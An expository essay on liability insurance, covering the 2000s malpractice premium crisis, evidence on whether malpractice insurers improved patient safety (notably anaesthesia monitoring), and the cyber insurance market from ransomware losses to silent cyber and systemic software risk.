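Insurers had overestimated the cost of claims in the late 1980s, and they corrected the error gradually during the 1990s. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums for policies that it expects to cost $105 million. In the same year, it finds that it has set aside $15 million too much for old claims. It therefore reports incurred losses of only $90 million, appears profitable and feels no pressure to raise prices. When the excess runs out, its incurred losses jump to $105 million even if the cost of claims has not changed.

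GAO's national figures fit this pattern. From 1988 to 1997, paid losses rose by about 3.0 per cent a year after inflation while incurred losses fell by 3.7 per cent a year. From 1998 to 2001, paid losses rose by 8.2 per cent a year and incurred losses by 18.7 per cent.

Harrington and colleagues asked whether some insurers had also underpriced their policies. They looked for a link between fast growth and later increases in loss estimates, as Harrington and Danzon had done for general liability insurance. They used 445 annual observations of insurers from 1994 to 1999.

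Among insurers whose premiums were growing, faster growth was strongly linked to later increases in loss estimates. In 1997–99, an insurer that grew 10 percentage points faster later raised its estimate of losses by about 12 points more, as a share of premiums. In 1994–96 the difference was only 3 or 4 points. Shrinking insurers showed no link, and for all insurers together it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Harrington and colleagues suggest that some of the shrinking companies were already in trouble from earlier mistakes and were cutting back. This is plausible, but the evidence of underpricing still comes from only part of the market.

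Some of the apparent underpricing may also reflect loss estimates that later proved too high. Harrington and colleagues measured losses using insurers' estimates from 2002, when many claims from the late 1990s were still open and insurers had become pessimistic. But general pessimism would not by itself explain why the fastest-growing companies made the largest revisions.

Insurers that specialised in malpractice, most of which had ties to doctors, grew more slowly than others. They also seem to have revised their estimates by less, although that result was borderline. Fast growth was a poor predictor of insolvency. Of ten insurers that became insolvent, three had grown unusually fast in 1994–99 and five unusually slowly. St. Paul had also grown more slowly than comparable insurers, but it had to raise its loss estimates. It may have been unlucky, or may have matched competitors' low prices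 to keep customers.

### Surplus and the insurers that left

The capacity-constraint model implies that a large loss of surplus should make insurers sell less cover and charge more for it. In 2004, Danzon, Epstein and Johnson tested both predictions on this crisis. Harrington and colleagues report that the tests showed no evidence that shocks to insurers' capital had raised premium rates, but some evidence that these shocks had led insurers to leave individual states. Small companies and recent entrants were much more likely to leave, and companies run by doctors were less likely to.

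Given this finding, the model's shortage of surplus helps to explain why some doctors lost their insurer, but not why the remaining insurers charged so much more. This is the second result against the model's account of prices, after Cummins and Danzon's study of the 1980s.

The test is not decisive, however. It controlled for influences that affected all insurers in the same year. A national shortage of surplus would be one of these, so the test could have missed the effect the model describes. Departures can also raise prices indirectly. GAO points out that when a large insurer leaves a state, the remaining insurers face less competition and may lack the surplus to replace its coverage. Black, Traczynski and Udalova (2022), in *How Do Insurers Price Medical Malpractice Insurance?*, also consider the 2004 study's method weak by current statistical standards, partly because it did not control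 for lasting differences between states.

The 2004 study found that upward revisions of loss estimates went together with both premium increases and insurer departures. An insurer that discovers its old policies will cost more than expected has less surplus, and it also learns that its next policies will probably cost more. The higher expected cost would raise premiums even if the insurer had plenty of surplus.

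### What insurers reported and what they paid

Texas was one of the states where doctors complained most about lawsuits, and it has recorded insured malpractice claims in detail since 1988. Black, Silver and colleagues (2005), in *Stability, Not Crisis*, used these records to see whether payments had risen before premiums did. Relative to population, the number of large paid claims (those over $25,000 in 1988 dollars) was roughly constant from 1990 to 2002, and the number of smaller ones fell.

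The average payment on a large claim rose by only 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year after inflation. Jury awards rose by an estimated 2.5 to 3.6 per cent a year, but the amounts actually paid after trials showed little or no trend. Legal defence costs grew faster, by more than 4 per cent a year. Including defence costs, the total cost of a large claim rose by 0.8 to 1.2 per cent a year, or by 12 to 18 per cent over the 14 years.

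Doctors' liability may have grown even though payments were stable. Silver, Zeiler and colleagues found in *Malpractice payouts and malpractice insurance* that the real value of Texas doctors' policies had shrunk, that claims often settled for exactly the policy limit, and that patients rarely collected more than the limit. Payments might have risen if the policies had kept their real value. Closed claims also reflect injuries from years earlier, so a sudden wave of new suits in 2001 would barely appear in records that end in 2002. And Texas may differ from Mississippi, where GAO found that payments more than doubled in three years.

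The Texas study and GAO's report disagree partly because they measure different things. Incurred losses include insurers' forecasts, so they can rise much faster than payments. *The Effects of Tort Reform on Medical Malpractice Insurers' Ultimate Losses* (Born, Viscusi and Baker, 2009), a study of damage caps, compared the losses insurers first reported for each year with their estimates for the same year five and ten years later. In the early 1980s the first reports were too low. From 1986 to 1997 they were too high, and the ten-year figures were even lower than the five-year ones. After 1997 the first reports seem to have been too low again, though many claims from those years were still open.

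Tom Baker, a law professor who co-wrote the study, argued in a book that reported losses jump in response to insurers' competitive needs. An article reposted by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog contrasts his view with the one held by Randall Bovbjerg of the Urban Institute, who was more sympathetic to doctors and insurers. The Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights' *False Accounting* (2005) went further than Baker and accused insurers of inflating their losses to justify higher premiums and limits on lawsuits. But its figures begin in the mid-1980s crisis, at the start of a decade in which insurers' first reports of losses were too high. Insurers reported too little in the early 1980s and late 1990s, which they would not have done if they always exaggerated. The pattern looks more like forecasters reacting late and then overreacting, although it does not rule out some deliberate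 exaggeration.

Black, Traczynski and Udalova compared premiums with actual payments and defence costs, rather than with insurers' forecasts of them, across most of the country. The average premium in their data rose from $23,600 in 2000 to $45,000 in 2005, while the ratio of premiums to costs per doctor rose from 2.71 to 5.04. Costs per doctor were therefore only about 3 per cent higher in 2005 than in 2000. They had risen moderately until 2003 and then started to fall, while premiums kept rising for two more years.

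The number of paid claims per doctor had begun to fall for injuries that occurred from 1999 onwards and for suits filed from 2001 onwards, so a coming wave of claims does not seem to explain why insurers raised prices. The ratio of premiums to costs also never returned to its old level, and it stayed close to 6 from 2009 to 2017.

The premium increases apparently proved larger than necessary, as they had in the 1980s. Black, Traczynski and Udalova describe the period from about 2005 as extraordinarily profitable for malpractice insurers, which repeatedly found that they had set aside more than they needed to pay claims. In 2003, GAO had argued that premiums were probably not excessive because insurers' profits were falling, but those profits came largely from policies sold before prices rose. GAO also left open whether the increases would turn out to be larger than necessary.

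The size of the ratio means little by itself, because it compares premiums in three specialties, two of them high-risk, with average costs for all doctors. The increase in the ratio is more informative, but it could be somewhat exaggerated if discounts became more common, because the premiums come from a survey of insurers' rates rather than from what doctors paid.

### Did damage caps help?

Born and colleagues used insurers' filings from 1984 to 2003 to study the effect of caps on damages for pain and suffering. Insurers revise their loss estimates for the company as a whole, not state by state, so the researchers measured the share of each insurer's business that came from states with caps. The average share rose from 11 per cent in 1984 to 47 per cent in 2003.

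Caps reduced losses and made insurers more profitable. The effect was greatest for companies whose losses were unusually high relative to their premiums, as one would expect of a rule that affects only large awards. After states adopted caps, losses five and seven years later were also lower than insurers had first reported, so insurers seem to have underestimated the savings. Part of that difference may instead have arisen because insurers everywhere began to overestimate their losses in the mid-1980s, just as many states were adopting caps.

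Both the 2006 and 2007 drafts of Born and colleagues' paper found that caps on pain and suffering damages helped insurers with high losses. The effect on the average insurer is less certain. The 2006 draft found no clear effect on the average insurer's reported losses. The 2007 draft found one, but it disappeared when the analysis accounted for lasting differences between companies.

Lower losses do not necessarily lead to lower premiums. Danzon, Epstein and Johnson found that premiums rose significantly less in states that had responded to earlier crises with caps of $500,000 or less and limits on joint and several liability. A study by Kilgore, Morrisey and Nelson linked the adoption of caps between 1991 and 2004 to premiums that were 17 to 25 per cent lower. Black, Traczynski and Udalova, who summarise that study, found a different result in states that adopted caps during the 2001–04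 crisis and its aftermath, and the table shows their ratios of premiums to costs.

| States | 1999–2001 | 2015–17 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2.30 | 4.56 |
| Cap adopted before the 1990s | 3.61 | 5.90 |
| Cap adopted in the early 2000s | 2.73 | 8.49 |
| Texas (cap adopted in 2003) | 2.48 | 12.29 |

In the states with new caps, premiums did not fall in line with costs, so insurers kept much of the saving for at least a decade. More competitors should have pushed premiums down, but Black, Traczynski and Udalova found no sign that they did and could not explain why. The ratio of premiums to costs had already started to rise two years before the caps. High premiums may therefore have helped persuade legislatures to adopt the caps, whether or not payments to patients had risen.

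### Claims, underpricing and the cycle

The measured increase in costs is too small to explain the national increase in premiums. Premiums in Black, Traczynski and Udalova's data were 91 per cent higher in 2005 than in 2000. A 3 per cent increase in costs, 7 per cent for lower investment returns and 2 or 3 per cent for reinsurance would together have raised premiums by about 13 per cent.

Earlier low prices could account for more. Harrington and colleagues estimate that policies sold in 1999 eventually lost insurers about 30 per cent of the premiums, even after allowing for investment income. Raising premiums by another 30 per cent to close that gap would bring the total increase to about 47 per cent, roughly half the actual increase. The calculation is rough, and the 1999 loss rests partly on estimates insurers made during the crisis. The rest would have to come from claims that insurers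 feared but never had to pay, or from weaker competition after so many insurers had left the market.

Rising claims explain more of the growth in premiums over longer periods and in particular states. Between 1981 and 2003, growth in first-reported losses accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in premium growth, and adding interest rates raised this to 76 per cent. But first-reported losses are insurers' own forecasts, so these figures partly reflect insurers raising their forecasts and prices together. When Black, Traczynski and Udalova compared premiums with actual costs per doctor across states and years, the correlation was only 0.38.

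The underwriting cycle is more useful for describing these swings than for predicting them. GAO reports that hard markets in property and liability insurance peaked about every six years until the mid-1970s. The next peak came ten years later, in 1985, and the one after that had not clearly arrived by 2003. An insurer relying on the six-year average would have expected that peak in 1991, near the start of almost a decade of flat premiums.

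## Whether malpractice insurers made medicine safer

Malpractice premiums swung widely between the 1970s and the early 2000s, often for reasons that had little to do with how well doctors treated their patients. Throughout that time, nearly all American doctors had insurance against the cost of their negligence. This could have made them less careful, or more careful if insurers pushed them to prevent injuries in order to save money on claims.

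*Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (Abraham, 2005) describes how nineteenth-century American courts feared that people who could insure against their own negligence would take less care. This worry predated liability insurance, which insurers began selling in the United States in the 1880s. Judges came to accept it, recognising that it need not undermine safety because insurers could charge riskier customers more.

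### Premiums that ignored a doctor's record

Malpractice insurers set their rates by specialty and region, so a doctor's own record hardly affected the price. According to Geistfeld (2005), in *Malpractice Insurance and the (Il)Legitimate Interests of the Medical Profession*, a part-time obstetrician who had never been sued usually paid as much as a full-time one in the same area. In 2002 one large Florida insurer charged obstetricians $201,376 a year in Dade County and $123,924 in Palm Beach County, about $77,000 less. Obstetricians could therefore lower their premiums far more by moving than by practising more safely.

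Experience rating would have rewarded safer doctors, but it is difficult because malpractice claims are rare. Suppose an ordinary doctor averages one claim every ten years and a dangerous doctor averages two. An insurer that raised premiums after a single claim would, after five years, have penalised about 39 per cent of the ordinary doctors and missed about 37 per cent of the dangerous ones. Claims also take years to resolve, so the most recent ones on a doctor's record are usually still undecided.

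A claim is also poor evidence that a doctor did anything wrong. Four studies estimated the share of claimants who were victims of malpractice at 17, 29, 46 and 54 per cent. Expert reviewers often disagree. In a study of hospital deaths, when one reviewer rated a death as definitely or probably preventable, a second reviewer had a 16 per cent chance of agreeing and an 18 per cent chance of rating it definitely not preventable. Geistfeld considers this unreliability the real obstacle to experience rating, since other researchers had shown that the statistical difficulties were manageable.

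Some insurers tried experience rating. Their surcharges ranged from about 10 to 200 per cent of the basic premium and usually lasted two or three years, but in several programmes they affected fewer than 1 per cent of doctors. New York and Massachusetts made a limited form of experience rating compulsory. Massachusetts never put its plan into effect because of political opposition, and New York's insurance department concluded that physicians were "unalterably opposed to merit rating".

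Geistfeld's preferred solution is to make hospitals or managed-care organisations liable instead of individual doctors. A large organisation has enough claims for its record to be statistically reliable. If 12,000 doctors each face one claim every ten years on average, an insurer should expect 1,200 claims a year, with a standard deviation of only about 35. The American Medical Association lobbied against a reform of this kind in the early 1990s.

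### The Harvard Medical Practice Study

The best-known evidence on how closely claims follow negligence comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which reviewed the records of more than 30,000 patients in New York hospitals in 1984. The reviewers found that treatment had injured patients in 3.7 per cent of admissions and that negligence had caused 27 per cent of these injuries (PSNet, *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, 2011). Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (*Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, 1991) matched the records to malpractice claims across the state and estimated that there were 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries.

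A negligently injured patient's chance of claiming was much lower than one in 7.6, because most of the claims in the sample did not involve what the reviewers considered a negligent injury. Only 8 of the 280 patients with negligent injuries filed a claim, from which Localio and colleagues estimate a statewide rate of 1.53 per cent. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, points out in *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* that the reviewers found no evidence of any medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims.

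Even a premium based entirely on a doctor's claims would therefore be a weak signal of safety. If 1.53 per cent of the 27,179 negligent injuries led to claims, those injuries account for about 416 of the 3,570 claims, or 12 per cent. Halving negligent injuries would reduce claims by only about 6 per cent. This estimate is based on eight patients, and the margin of error allows for an effect twice as large or none. Payments are more closely related to negligence than claims are. Other figures from the study, which Geistfeld cites, imply that slightly more than half the patients who received money had been victims of malpractice, so halving negligence might reduce the number of payments by about a quarter.

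The Harvard team also estimated that the threat of being sued reduced negligent injuries in hospitals by 29 per cent, but the result was not statistically significant. The researchers tried several other methods, could not agree on how to interpret the results and never submitted them for publication. Hyman and Silver (2005), in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.*, still consider this the best available evidence and think it shows a modest benefit. By contrast, *From Medical Malpractice to Quality Assurance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says no empirical evidence shows that the threat of malpractice suits makes doctors more careful.

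Any deterrence would also come from liability, and insurance might weaken it. According to *Liability and Liability Insurance*, doctors carried virtually complete cover with high limits, so most paid little or nothing towards damages. They still had other reasons to avoid a lawsuit, including its effect on their reputation and the time it would take.

### How anaesthesia became safer

Anaesthesia is the strongest case that malpractice insurance can make medicine safer. In the early 1980s anaesthetists were 3 per cent of insured American doctors but accounted for 11 per cent of the money paid to injured patients, according to *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999). In many areas their premiums were two to three times the average for all doctors. In April 1982 a television documentary warned that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage from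 anaesthesia. Hyman and Silver report that Ellison Pierce, who led the American Society of Anesthesiologists' safety campaign, later said malpractice claims and bad publicity had forced the society to act.

Because premiums depended on specialty, a single anaesthetist had little to gain financially from being more careful. But the specialty as a whole could lower its premiums by reducing its claims, and it had a professional society that could organise the effort.

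Serious accidents were too rare for one hospital to learn much from its own. In 1984 Pierce, then the society's president, started a project to study insurers' files on closed claims, which contained medical records, witness statements, expert opinions and the amount paid. Thirty-five insurance organisations eventually gave access to their files. Volunteer anaesthetists visited the insurers and recorded each case on a standard form, and the society paid all the project's costs.

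Among the first 900 claims, the reviewers found 14 young, healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. Six died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage, although their doctors had treated them appropriately by the standards of the time. Seeing 14 cases together led the reviewers to suspect that the usual treatment did not get enough blood to the brain, whereas a doctor who saw only one might have thought it a freak accident. The reviewers recommended giving adrenaline earlier.

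Breathing problems were the most common. *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990) found them in 522 of 1,541 claims, and 85 per cent of these patients died or suffered brain damage. Some got too little air, and in others the breathing tube had gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe. The reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented 72 per cent of these injuries.

Two devices could warn the anaesthetist in time. A pulse oximeter measures blood oxygen through the skin, and a capnometer measures carbon dioxide in the breath. In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, reviewers judged that using both could have prevented 93 per cent of the accidents that extra monitoring might have prevented. These potentially preventable accidents cost 11 times as much as the others. The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which may have made the accidents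 look easier to prevent than they were.

Monitoring could pay for itself by preventing only a few accidents. *Anesthetic mishaps and the cost of monitoring* (Whitcher, Ream and colleagues, 1988) estimated that insurers paid about 1.5 claims for every 10,000 anaesthetics. If each claim cost $200,000, the median payment for a breathing-related injury, claims would come to $30 per anaesthetic, or $30,000 a year for an operating theatre treating 1,000 patients annually.

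Harvard's nine teaching hospitals were early to set mandatory minimum standards for monitoring patients during anaesthesia. A committee chaired by Eichhorn wrote the standards after the hospitals' anaesthesia premiums rose rapidly. The committee expected resistance from doctors but met none, and it considered the standards affordable for any hospital. The anaesthesia department imposed the standards, and CRICO, the captive insurer that covers Harvard's medical institutions, rewarded the results by cutting anaesthetists' annual premiums by a third in one year, from $17,690 to $11,750.

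The American Society of Anesthesiologists soon adopted national standards. By late 1988, 320 Massachusetts anaesthetists who followed them were paying 20 per cent less for insurance, and those who did so in Oregon were paying 15 per cent less. These discounts avoided the main difficulty with experience rating, because an insurer can check whether an anaesthetist uses a monitor without waiting years for claims or deciding who was to blame for an injury.

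### How much was due to monitoring?

Hyman and Silver and Cheney report large improvements.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from anaesthesia | 1 in 10,000 to 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 about a decade later |
| Anaesthesia's share of malpractice insurance costs | 11% | 3.6% about 15 years later |
| Deaths and brain damage as a share of anaesthesia claims | 56% in the 1970s | 31% in the early 1990s |
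| Average annual premium | about $18,000 in 1985 | $18,000 in 2002 |

The fall in deaths is the most impressive figure in the table and the most disputed. A 2002 study by Robert Lagasse put the death rate at about 1 in 13,000 and found it had been stable. Others replied that anaesthetists were now treating much frailer patients, which could hide an improvement in safety.

The share of claims that involve death or brain damage could also fall because more patients claim for minor injuries. Cheney could not calculate the risk per operation because nobody knew how many anaesthetics the insured doctors had given. He thinks the drop in premiums points to a real reduction in severe injuries. The soft market of the 1990s, when malpractice cover was cheap for most doctors, may explain part of that drop, but it would not explain why anaesthesia's share of costs fell by two-thirds.

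The types of injury provide better evidence that monitoring helped. Claims for severe injuries from inadequate ventilation and misplaced tubes became less common after the monitors arrived. Those from difficult intubation, where the anaesthetist struggles to insert the tube, stayed about as common. This is expected, because a monitor does not make the tube easier to insert. In Massachusetts, expensive claims for oxygen deprivation disappeared in 1988, when nearly all anaesthetists started using both devices.

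However, in the same period hospitals also shortened trainees' hours, standardised the operation of anaesthesia machines and fitted the machines with safety devices. No controlled comparison separates the effects of these changes from those of monitoring. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of research, notes that the reported improvements in anaesthesia were not tested for statistical significance.

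Insurers' share of the credit is even harder to determine. They provided the files, and their premiums gave the specialty a reason to act, but doctors paid for the research and wrote the standards. Good monitors were also becoming available, so hospitals might have bought them anyway. Cheney accepts that the society might have written its standards without the claims data, though he says no other substantive national evidence existed.

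### Do liability insurers reduce harm?

Insurers have tried to prevent injuries in other parts of medicine too. *How Liability Insurers Protect Patients and Improve Safety* (Baker and Silver, 2019) describes six ways they do so. Insurers identify poor doctors to institutions that can act, charge according to risk or refuse cover, collect data on the causes of accidents, inspect medical facilities, teach doctors to manage risk, and support patient safety organisations. Refusing cover can be a severe penalty because a doctor without insurance cannot work with most hospitals, and in some states cannot practise at all, according to the Cato Institute's *Could Mandatory Caps on Medical Malpractice Damages Harm Consumers?*

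In the mid-1990s, CRICO's loss-prevention staff noticed a worrying trend in breast cancer claims. They reviewed the cases with leading clinicians, who produced a step-by-step guide to breast care. An article published by PSNet reports that these claims later fell significantly and attributes the fall partly to the guide, but the article reflects the insurer's own view of its work.

Baker and Silver acknowledge that a list of insurers' activities cannot show whether insurance makes patients safer overall. Sceptics, including Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, doubt that it often does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), by Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, applies the debate to AI developers. It explains that insurers' safety efforts must prevent more harm than insurance causes by making people less careful. Suppose uninsured doctors would negligently injure 100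 patients a year, insurance raises that to 120, and insurers' inspections bring it down to 110. The inspections have prevented ten injuries, but patients are still worse off than they would be without insurance. Since nearly all American doctors are insured, researchers cannot easily measure what would happen without it.

Insurers can also save money by preventing claims without preventing injuries. Trout reports that critics have found insurers encouraging policyholders to hide information or complete box-ticking exercises to avoid liability. In New York, perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of negligent injuries led to a claim, so an insurer could ignore most of these injuries at little cost. Anaesthesia accidents were harder to ignore because the injuries were often exceptionally severe and patients did not usually know their anaesthetist well enough to hesitate before suing.

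### Why anaesthesia was unusual

Anaesthetists faced a recurring failure that was easy to recognise. Patients were not getting enough oxygen, and a cheap device could detect this within minutes. An insurer could also confirm that a hospital had the device, which is more than cyber insurers could later learn from their customer questionnaires. Few medical errors are as simple. *Medication Safety in Anesthesiology* (Urman, Boden and colleagues, 2026), a study of claims closed between 2012 and 2022, found that medication errors remained a concern despite longstanding guidelines on how to avoid them.

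The specialty also had claims data from many insurers. A single insurer has little reason to pay for research that its competitors can use for free. If a $1 million study would save malpractice insurers $5 million in total, an insurer with a tenth of the market would save only $500,000, so it would not pay for the study alone. The society solved this problem by raising the money from anaesthetists, who would all benefit from lower premiums.

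CRICO had a further advantage because the institutions it insured also owned it and were unlikely to leave. An insurer that spends $100 to prevent $30 of claims a year recovers its money only if the customer stays for at least four years. A commercial insurer may lose that customer to a cheaper competitor after one or two years.

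## Cyber insurance and the ransomware losses of 2019–22

Cyber insurance covers losses from data breaches and attacks on computer systems, including the policyholder's own losses, such as lost sales, and claims by people whose data was stolen. In 2002, after a breach at a state data centre exposed information about thousands of government employees, California passed the first American law requiring companies to report thefts of personal data. People who learned of a theft could then sue, and insurers began to cover the cost. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach and $170,000 on notifying people.

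American officials hoped that cyber insurers would also improve security. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand the market. In theory, insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, give discounts to companies that took them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could. Mill insurers had done something similar with sprinklers in the nineteenth century.

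### Cheap cover, then ransomware

Cyber cover became cheaper in the late 2010s as more businesses bought it. Figures in the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021) by the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, imply that the average premium per policy fell by 14 per cent between 2016 and 2019. Insurers could afford this because they paid few claims. Their loss ratio (claims as a percentage of premiums) was 32.4 per cent in 2017, according to Trout, who puts the usual target at 40 to 60 per cent.

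Then claims surged for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. The average loss ratio of the 20 largest insurance groups rose from 44.6 per cent in 2019 to 66.9 per cent in 2020. At AIG, CNA and Sompo it was over 100 per cent, so claims and legal defence alone cost these groups more than they collected in cyber premiums.

Insurers responded by raising prices sharply. The broker Marsh recorded rises of 96 per cent in the United States in the third quarter of 2021 and 130 per cent in the fourth, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Keep Moderating, With Exception of Cyber* (2022). S&P Global (2022) reported that some policyholders' prices in London rose by more than 300 per cent. For some industries, insurers also cut the maximum cover from $10 million to $5 million, and they made customers bear more of each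 loss.

The premiums and policy counts in the table come from the 2021 report and the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). The loss ratios come from Trout, the NAIC and the rating agency AM Best. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Year | Average premium per policy | Loss ratio | Approximate claims cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $726 | 32% | $240 |
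| 2019 | $683 | 45% | $300 |
| 2020 | $685 | 67% | $460 |
| 2021 | $1,288 | 66% | $850 |
| 2022 | $1,856 | 43% | $800 |
| 2024 | $1,621 | 49% | $790 |

The claims costs are rough, because the loss ratios cover slightly different groups of policies. The mix of policies also changed, with much of the growth after 2020 coming from insurers that specialise in large or unusual risks. But between 2021 and 2022 the premium per policy rose by 44 per cent while the claims cost fell by only about 6 per cent, so higher prices probably accounted for most of the recovery in profits. In *US Cyber-Insurance Market Saw Dramatic Premium Growth in 2022*, AM Best also credited stricter underwriting and a fall in ransomware attacks.

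Unlike in the malpractice and general liability crises, insurers in this hard market were reacting mainly to new claims they could already see, rather than to bad news about policies they had sold years before. Cyber claims tend to close much faster than malpractice claims. In the NAIC's data for 2024, insurers had already closed 82 per cent of reported claims. Cyber insurers could therefore recognise and correct their mistake within about two years.

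The pandemic probably worsened the losses of 2020 and 2021, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019, before the pandemic. Trout attributes the losses to employees suddenly working from home on poorly protected systems during the pandemic. He argues that insurers had failed to foresee a pandemic but had priced cyber risk itself fairly well, since loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels. But American insurers collected $7.1 billion in premiums in 2024, compared with $2.3 billion in 2019. Loss ratios recovered because customers were paying far more, and the higher cost of claims outlasted the lockdowns.

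### Falling prices in 2025–26

Prices have been falling worldwide since the third quarter of 2023, according to S&P Global. The decline had slowed by the third quarter of 2026, when Marsh recorded a fall of 4 per cent globally and no change in the United States (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*).

Claims have meanwhile been growing relative to premiums. The American loss ratio reached 53 per cent in 2025, its second consecutive annual rise. An AM Best analyst quoted by Reinsurance News said that prices had risen immediately in response to the ransomware surge, but this time were still falling. Claims by third parties, such as customers whose data were exposed in a breach, are up 30 per cent, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). These claims usually take longer to settle, so insurers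 may discover later that they charged too little, as general liability insurers did in the early 1980s.

Cyber insurance is still profitable, and global premiums passed $16 billion in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). But competition is affecting what policies cover. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* warns that some insurers are extending cover for business lost when a supplier suffers a cyber incident. Snape (2026) argues in *Cyber's soft market is masking a coverage squeeze* that low premiums may hide exclusions and low limits for companies that depend on outside technology. Both can happen in the same market, with some insurers taking on more shared risk than they charge for while some customers buy less protection than they expect.

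### NotPetya and silent cyber

In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It cost about $10 billion, of which insurers covered about $3 billion. The drug maker Merck, one of the largest victims, claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance.

Merck's case is an example of "silent cyber", meaning cover for cyber losses under a policy not written with them in mind. The insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action", and Western governments had blamed the attack on the Russian military. A New Jersey trial court ruled for Merck, and in 2023 an appeal court agreed that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack of this kind on a civilian company. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court ruled. The food company Mondelez had settled a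 similar dispute with Zurich in 2022. As with the pollution exclusion, insurers had relied on old wording to exclude a loss that its drafters had not imagined.

Trout notes that NotPetya barely affected cyber insurers' loss ratio and concludes that they had priced in such an event. The figures do not support this very well. American cyber premiums were $1.9 billion in 2017, so a loss ratio of 32.4 per cent means about $610 million of claims from all causes. Merck's NotPetya claim alone was more than twice that. Most of the $3 billion in insured losses must have fallen on other kinds of policy or on insurers outside these figures, and a property insurer that did not know it was covering cyberattacks could not have charged for them.

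Insurers removed silent cyber mainly by rewriting their other policies. In 2019 Lloyd's of London told its members that every policy must either expressly cover cyber losses or exclude them, starting with property policies in January 2020. American insurers also added cyber exclusions to standard policies, and reinsurers pressed for clearer wording. Because most property policies last a year, insurers could replace the old wording much faster than they could end their liability for asbestos claims under old policies.

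The exclusions left some businesses without cover. In 2020 only 47 per cent of Marsh's clients bought cyber insurance, and the NAIC noted that companies often believed their ordinary business policies would pay for a cyber loss.

Cyber insurers also rewrote their war exclusions, and many now exclude state-sponsored attacks. The new wording addresses the courts' objection in Merck's case, but state sponsorship can be hard to prove. The United States and Britain did not publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until nearly eight months after the attack, and a company whose computers are down needs to know much sooner whether its insurer will pay.

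### Hidden incidents and adaptable attackers

Insurers started with data breaches partly because the law required companies to report them. Victims of ransomware and most other attacks had no such duty, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Even the size of the ransomware surge is uncertain. In its 2021 report, the NAIC cited one estimate that attacks had grown by 62 per cent since 2019 and another that incidents had increased by 400 per cent in 2020 alone. Insurers would have set very different prices depending on which figure they used. In 2022, twenty years after California passed its data breach law, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents.

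Even better records would describe only past attacks, and hackers, unlike an obstetrician's patients, change their behaviour to defeat precautions. Early ransomware only encrypted files, so a victim with good backups could often restore them without paying. Attackers then began stealing the data first and threatening to publish it, which backups can't prevent. The NAIC's 2025 report describes a further shift towards break-ins that use no malicious software, including a 442 per cent rise in attempts to trick people over the telephone.

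### Questionnaires and crude prices

A cyber insurer usually assesses a new customer with a long questionnaire. The insurer might ask whether the company encrypts its data and whether employees need a second proof of identity besides a password (multi-factor authentication). A truthful "yes" can be misleading, because the company may have set up the encryption badly or forgotten to protect some old accounts. A technical inspection would reveal more, but many insurers lack the expertise to do one. Brokers and customers also prefer a simple application, so an insurer that insists on an inspection may lose the sale.

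Most insurers therefore base prices on a company's revenue and industry, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. Suppose a retailer pays an annual premium of $40,000 and spends $20,000 on better security, which reduces its expected insured claims from $30,000 to $15,000. If its premium stays the same, the insurer keeps the $15,000 saving. The retailer benefits only by avoiding losses that its policy does not cover, and that benefit may be worth less than $20,000. Malpractice insurers similarly gave surgeons little reward for being careful.

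*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise says that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never built the infrastructure to verify what customers told them.

### Shared software and the PHP flaws

An insurer can spread hurricane risk by selling policies in different regions, but cyber risk is harder to spread because companies in every region and industry use the same few operating systems and cloud services. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Insurers absorbed the insured loss, estimated at between $400 million and $1.5 billion, without raising prices much.

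A worse event could cost insurers several years of premiums. Trout lists a 2023 estimate by Coalition, a cyber insurer, that American insurers face a loss of $30 billion about once in 250 years, which is about three times what American customers paid for cyber cover in 2023. Much of the loss would pass to reinsurers, which took on 50 to 65 per cent of global cyber premiums in 2022. But five reinsurers hold about 62 per cent of the cyber reinsurance market, so if one or two withdrew, many insurers would have to sell less cover, as happened in general liability after 1984.

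In October 2026 two flaws in PHP, a programming language, showed insurers how such an event might begin. The flaws let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in, and PHP runs about 70 per cent of the websites whose server language is known. *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton 2026) reports that PHP's developers issued fixes on 21 October, but Amazon had seen attempts to exploit the flaws four days earlier.

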